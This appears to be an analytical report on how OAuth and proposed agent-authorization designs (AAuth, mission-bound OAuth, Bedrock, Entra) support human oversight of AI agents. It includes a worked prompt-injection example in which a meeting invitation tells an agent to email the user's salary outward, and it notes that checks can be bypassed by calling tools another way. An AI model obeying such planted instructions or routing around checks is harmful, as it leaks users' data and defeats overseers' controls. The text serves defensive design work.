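OAuth has the client start the exchange, so an agent's own software has to make the request that would restrain it. This affects pause, demotion and escalation. Of the six, it is the most clearly a matter of convention. OAuth's designers had in mind an application that knows when it needs access, such as the budgeting service in the bank example, so they had the client ask. An authorization server could just as well accept a message from a manager.

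OAuth has no role for an overseer, such as a manager, who owns neither the data nor the agent. Its four roles are the resource owner, the client, the authorization server and the resource server. The overseer can act only through one of these, for instance by asking an administrator to change a setting.

### Each server receives a call, not the workflow

Limits on total use and audits that span several companies are hard to implement. Both require a shared record of earlier calls, but designers can choose which component keeps it and whether other components may query it.

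Even a server that records its calls can miss a repeated one. Services normally detect duplicates by an identifier that stays the same when software retries a request. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by making a new plan, such as splitting a payment in two or switching to another tool, and the identifier would then no longer match.

### What the Surapani review found

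Surapani and colleagues tested the same building blocks from another direction. In their September 2026 review they derived seven requirements for agent authorization from the literature. They then rated ten families of mechanisms, one of which is OAuth with OpenID Connect, and three configurations that combine mechanisms:

| Requirement | OAuth and OpenID Connect | MCP with OAuth 2.1, one company | Amazon Bedrock Agents | Two companies using A2A |
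|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace each call to a verified chain of people and agents | Partial | Partial | Substantial | None |
| State delegated authority explicitly | Substantial | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Never widen authority at a later step | None | None | None | None |
| Limit what an agent can learn by combining sources | None | None | None | None |
| End authority when the task changes | Substantial | Substantial | Substantial | None |
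| Check every call independently of the model | None | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Keep tamper-resistant records that lead to a person | None | Partial | Substantial | None |

The review supports the premises about tasks and workflows. Surapani and colleagues trace the shared failures to one cause: components pass each other a credential without the task it is meant for. In Amazon's service, for example, one agent calls another under permissions that belong to its role instead of passing on a narrowed part of what the user delegated.

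Of all the requirements, the ten families meet the limit on combined information least well, and none rates above partial on it. An assistant with access to a calendar, a location history and an address book can infer relationships that no single source reveals. Preventing this requires memory across calls, as does enforcing a shared budget.

The ratings are judgements about documents, and Surapani and colleagues didn't test any running system. They conducted a narrative review, selecting their sources from about 180 candidates, and don't claim to have covered the field systematically. Two of the researchers rated the 70 combinations of mechanism and requirement separately and at first disagreed on nine. A rating of "none" means that the review's sources contained no suitable mechanism.

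Two results need caution. The results in the two-company column partly follow from the assumption by Surapani and colleagues that the companies share no identity provider, policy vocabulary or log. The "none" for OAuth on widening authority reflects only what OAuth requires, since Kumar's profile uses OAuth's existing parts alone to forbid wider tokens.

The seven requirements also don't include resuming after a pause. Human approval appears in the discussion but isn't a separate requirement. The review therefore offers less support for the claim that OAuth's design makes pausing and escalation hard.

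### Moving the enforcement point

Surapani and colleagues also illustrate their trade-off between context and control with an example attack. A user asks an agent to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address. The agent tries to read the salary from the personnel system and then to email it.

An ideal check refuses both calls. The user's task allowed only reading the calendar, and the idea came from an untrusted invitation. The check doesn't need to recognise the sentence as an attack. Real checks have less information:

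| Position of the check | Information available | Result for the email |
|---|---|---|
| Next to the model | Tool name and arguments | Can block it, but can't tell that an invitation prompted it; a sub-agent can avoid the check by calling the tool another way |
| Around the email tool | The recipient as well | Can refuse all outside recipients, but can't distinguish this email from one the user requested |
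| In a gateway at the email service | A valid token and an outside recipient | Must refuse every outside email or allow this one |
| In the orchestrator, with a record of sources | The task and what influenced each call | Can refuse this email alone, but can't stop a call that bypasses the orchestrator |

Only a check at the email service can guarantee that a call that bypasses the orchestrator still fails, so Surapani and colleagues recommend several layers.

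This worked example has no measurements, but its reasoning is sound and also applies to human escalation. A gateway can enforce the rule "ask me before emailing outsiders", but enforcing "ask me if the idea wasn't mine" requires the orchestrator's records, which OAuth has no way to send to the email service.

### How one draft became narrower

Kumar's OAuth profile shows how oversight controls can drop out of a specification. Its August revision moved budgets, audit, policy, events and credential vaults outside the "interoperable core" that every conforming product must implement.

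The revision improved the draft by removing web addresses that belonged to Kumar's own product, Grantex, and replacing custom claims with standard ones. It also made authenticated human consent mandatory and tied tokens to the agent's key. It kept a useful audit rule that a product must not present a hash chain signed only by its operator as evidence independent of that operator.

The remaining core mostly covers what a client and an authorization server must agree on to exchange tokens. Kumar sets seven conditions for recovering when a network failure loses the reply to a refresh request, and recommends a recovery window of at most 300 seconds. By contrast, delegation depth and the revocation of derived tokens get only brief advice.

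The profile also defines no new claims or endpoints (addresses where a server accepts a particular kind of message). Engineers usually prefer this because existing software needs fewer changes. But OAuth has no message that lets an overseer pause an agent, and a profile with this rule can't add one.

### Leaving policy and audit to others

The AIMS draft advises against standardizing a policy format, yet requires a policy to be versioned and reviewable, and to support "consistent evaluation across the components" involved in a task. A company can arrange that for its own components, but two companies would first have to agree on what each other's rules mean when a task involves both.

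At the OAuth group's June meeting, George Fletcher asked whether to make audit another group's responsibility and keep only "the low level bits" in OAuth, according to the IETF minutes. The IETF then declined to hold the session that might have created such a group.

Together, these decisions leave an overseer's controls to groups that may never exist, though each decision is reasonable by itself. An OAuth expert may well know little about audit storage, and a group with 32 new drafts to consider cannot take on everything.

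### The defence of a small core

The best defence of these choices is that companies implement short specifications and ignore long ones. OAuth lets each service define what its scopes mean, so banks, mail providers and photo sites could all use it. The Grant Management draft, which required more work from implementers, seems to have stalled.

Many deployments also don't need much more. For a company with one agent and a fixed set of tools, Surapani and colleagues still consider agent identity and independent checks essential and audit important for compliance, but they regard explicit delegation and limits on combined information as less urgent. Requiring such a company to implement delegation chains would burden it for little benefit.

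The other half of the defence is that platforms can add oversight above the core. Commercial products show how far that works.

### What platforms add, and where it stops

WorkOS's *OAuth's On-Behalf-Of flow for AI agents* (2026) describes Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which adds claims to Microsoft's tokens so that a service can tell an agent from an ordinary program. An administrator could use these claims to restrict an agent without restricting the employee it works for. Entra Agent ID is already in production and works well among Microsoft's own products.

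The extra claims are specific to Microsoft. An airline's server would probably ignore a claim called `xms_act_fct` unless its developers had written code for it. Even with that code, the server could determine from the claim only that an agent was calling, not that a manager had paused it.

Amazon Bedrock Agents goes further on enforcement. Each agent runs under a role in Amazon's access-control system, and each function it can use has a policy listing the roles that may call it. Surapani and colleagues note that every call passes through this check. If a company built the Tokyo booking on Bedrock, its administrator could remove the agent's role from the payment function's policy and restore it later. The agent could keep searching for flights in the meantime. Within Amazon's platform, this allows both scoped demotion and resumption.

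But the role belongs to the agent, and Amazon's permissions don't represent the human the agent is acting for. Removing the role from the policy would therefore stop payments for every customer who uses that agent. To stop them for one traveller, the developers would have to put the traveller's identity into their own code. The policy also doesn't control what happens after the payment function calls an outside company. If that company's own agent has already started buying the ticket, changing the policy in Amazon doesn't stop the purchase.

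A gateway for agents' calls can support most of the five controls, even for services that have never adopted an oversight standard, because it can refuse calls, hold them for approval, and count spending across all the agents behind it. AgentBound, a research system that Surapani and colleagues cite, restricts MCP servers without requiring changes to them. But like the recruiting employer's gateway, it can't stop outside agents that hold their own credentials.

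The defence therefore holds for a company that controls its agents, tools and logs. When the work crosses to another company, the two have no common platform on which to add the missing controls. Surapani and colleagues also found that tracing, revocation and audit work well inside one organisation but fail at its boundary.

### AAuth: a server for the person

Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, has proposed a different set of building blocks in AAuth. Every agent has its own signing key, and every user has a person server that takes part throughout the task. For the Tokyo booking, a simplified exchange would be:

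1. The agent sends the person server a mission, which is a plain-language description of the task, and may list the tools and services it expects to use.
2. The user reads the mission, asks questions if necessary, and edits or approves it. The person server returns the approved text with a hash.
3. The agent calls the payment service and presents a token that carries this hash. The service replies with a signed statement of the access it requires.
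4. The agent takes the statement to the person server, which compares the request with the mission and its history. It asks the user if necessary and then issues a token for the payment service.
5. The agent signs its payment request and presents the new token.

This changes several of the six premises and gives an overseer a place in the protocol. There is no refresh token, so each renewal goes back to the payment service and then the person server, and either can refuse. The payment service can require further authorization at any time, even from an agent with a valid token. The person, an administrator or a management service can also manage the mission at a separate address that the agent doesn't use.

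Human escalation fits this design well. A booking service can leave a request pending while the agent waits for the user to confirm the payment. The agent can also ask the person server before an action that no outside service controls, such as writing a file, but this check depends on a cooperative agent because the agent has to initiate it.

The other controls are less complete. A mission is either active or terminated, with no suspended state. A person server could still create a pause by withholding new tokens while the mission stays active, but tokens already issued might keep working until they expire or someone revokes them. Hardt's example mission to plan a trip to Japan includes a budget of "around $5k". This is ordinary text that the person server has to interpret, and nothing in the format keeps a running total.

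AAuth limits sub-agents to a single level, and a sub-agent must obtain its authority through its parent (Hardt). The user can't choose a different depth limit, and the limit doesn't cover a service that acts as an agent when it calls another service.

For audit, the hash links a token to the exact mission the user approved. An outsider could verify the link if the person server or the user disclosed the mission's text. The mission log is less reliable evidence, because the agent reports some of its own actions after performing them and could leave one out.

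The person server holds the user's missions and the history of the agent's activity, which creates a privacy risk and makes the server an attractive target for attackers. Services also have to update their infrastructure to support new kinds of tokens and signatures, although Hardt designed the protocol so that each party could adopt it separately. In June, Hardt counted three deployments, with four more on the way, and was unsure whether AAuth had enough traction yet. The design is still changing, and went from four ways of accessing a service in August to five in September.

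### Missions inside OAuth

Karl McGuinness, who also wrote the draft on OAuth actor chains, would add a mission to OAuth and keep the rest. McGuinness's *Mission-Bound OAuth* distinguishes between whether a request is permitted now and whether the delegated work should still be running. OAuth handles only the first question. *The Mission Is the Missing Abstraction*, also by McGuinness, compares the authority an agent needs to a power of attorney, because a credential can remain secure after the work behind it is no longer authorized.

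In McGuinness's July draft, published by the IETF (2026), the authorization server keeps a lasting record of each approved mission. Every access token issued for that mission carries a `mission` claim, and the server checks the mission's state before issuing another. In the Tokyo booking, cancelling the trip would stop new tokens for the flight search, the payment and the hotel together, so the user wouldn't have to find and revoke each grant.

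Tokens already in use are still a problem if services check them offline. The draft also leaves enforcement of individual actions to a separate, optional layer, so it doesn't by itself hold the $847 payment for approval.

| Control | Hardt's AAuth | McGuinness's missions in OAuth |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Assemblable, by withholding new tokens | Assemblable, by withholding new tokens |
| Scoped demotion | Assemblable at the next token | Assemblable at the next token |
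| Delegation limit | One level of sub-agents specified; total absent | Optional record of the agents involved |
| Human escalation | Specified, but software may decide | Left to a separate layer |
| Audit binding | Specified in part, through the mission's hash | Specified in part, through the `mission` claim |

McGuinness's approach is easier to adopt than AAuth because services could keep accepting OAuth tokens. But it is an early individual draft, and someone still has to translate "book the cheapest flight" into permissions. In *The Mission Shaping Problem*, McGuinness concedes that this translation may be incomplete and relies on containment (firm limits on what the agent can reach) to keep the system safe. In their presentation *From Scopes To Intent*, Okta employees Hingnikar and Aguiar quote McGuinness's advice to treat missions for open-ended agents "more as a governance record than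 as a safety guarantee". That advice seems right for AAuth too, because a person server will approve the wrong request if it misinterprets a mission.

McGuinness ends the series on mission-bound OAuth by questioning whether OAuth is the right place for the idea, and welcomes its addition to Hardt's protocol in *AAuth Now Has a Mission Layer*.

### Replace OAuth or extend it?

At the June meeting, Hardt argued that OAuth "doesn't have the right foundation for what we need", though he agreed that people should keep using it if it meets their needs. OAuth is designed for clients that register with each authorization server and know in advance what permissions they need. An agent may discover a service halfway through a task and need a decision long after the user has left.

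Pieter Kasselman said that people with existing OAuth deployments need pragmatic fixes soon, while replacing infrastructure could take nearly a decade. Kasselman accepted that OAuth might eventually need a bigger overhaul but wanted to keep filling the gaps in the meantime.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) come close to combining these positions in *Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis*. They find "fundamental mismatches" between agents' needs and OAuth 2.0 but present their analysis as a basis for new OAuth extensions. Kumar is more conservative, holding that agents justify a stricter profile but not a replacement.

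Kasselman's case for extending OAuth is stronger for the next few years. Most of the links between OAuth's building blocks and weak oversight are matters of convention, so extensions can change them, and a payment service that already has an authorization server has less to build. Hardt is right that extensions tend to preserve the old roles, and AAuth gives the overseer a role that OAuth lacks. But a new protocol doesn't necessarily include every control. AAuth's missions have only two states, neither of them suspended, although Hardt was free to add a third.
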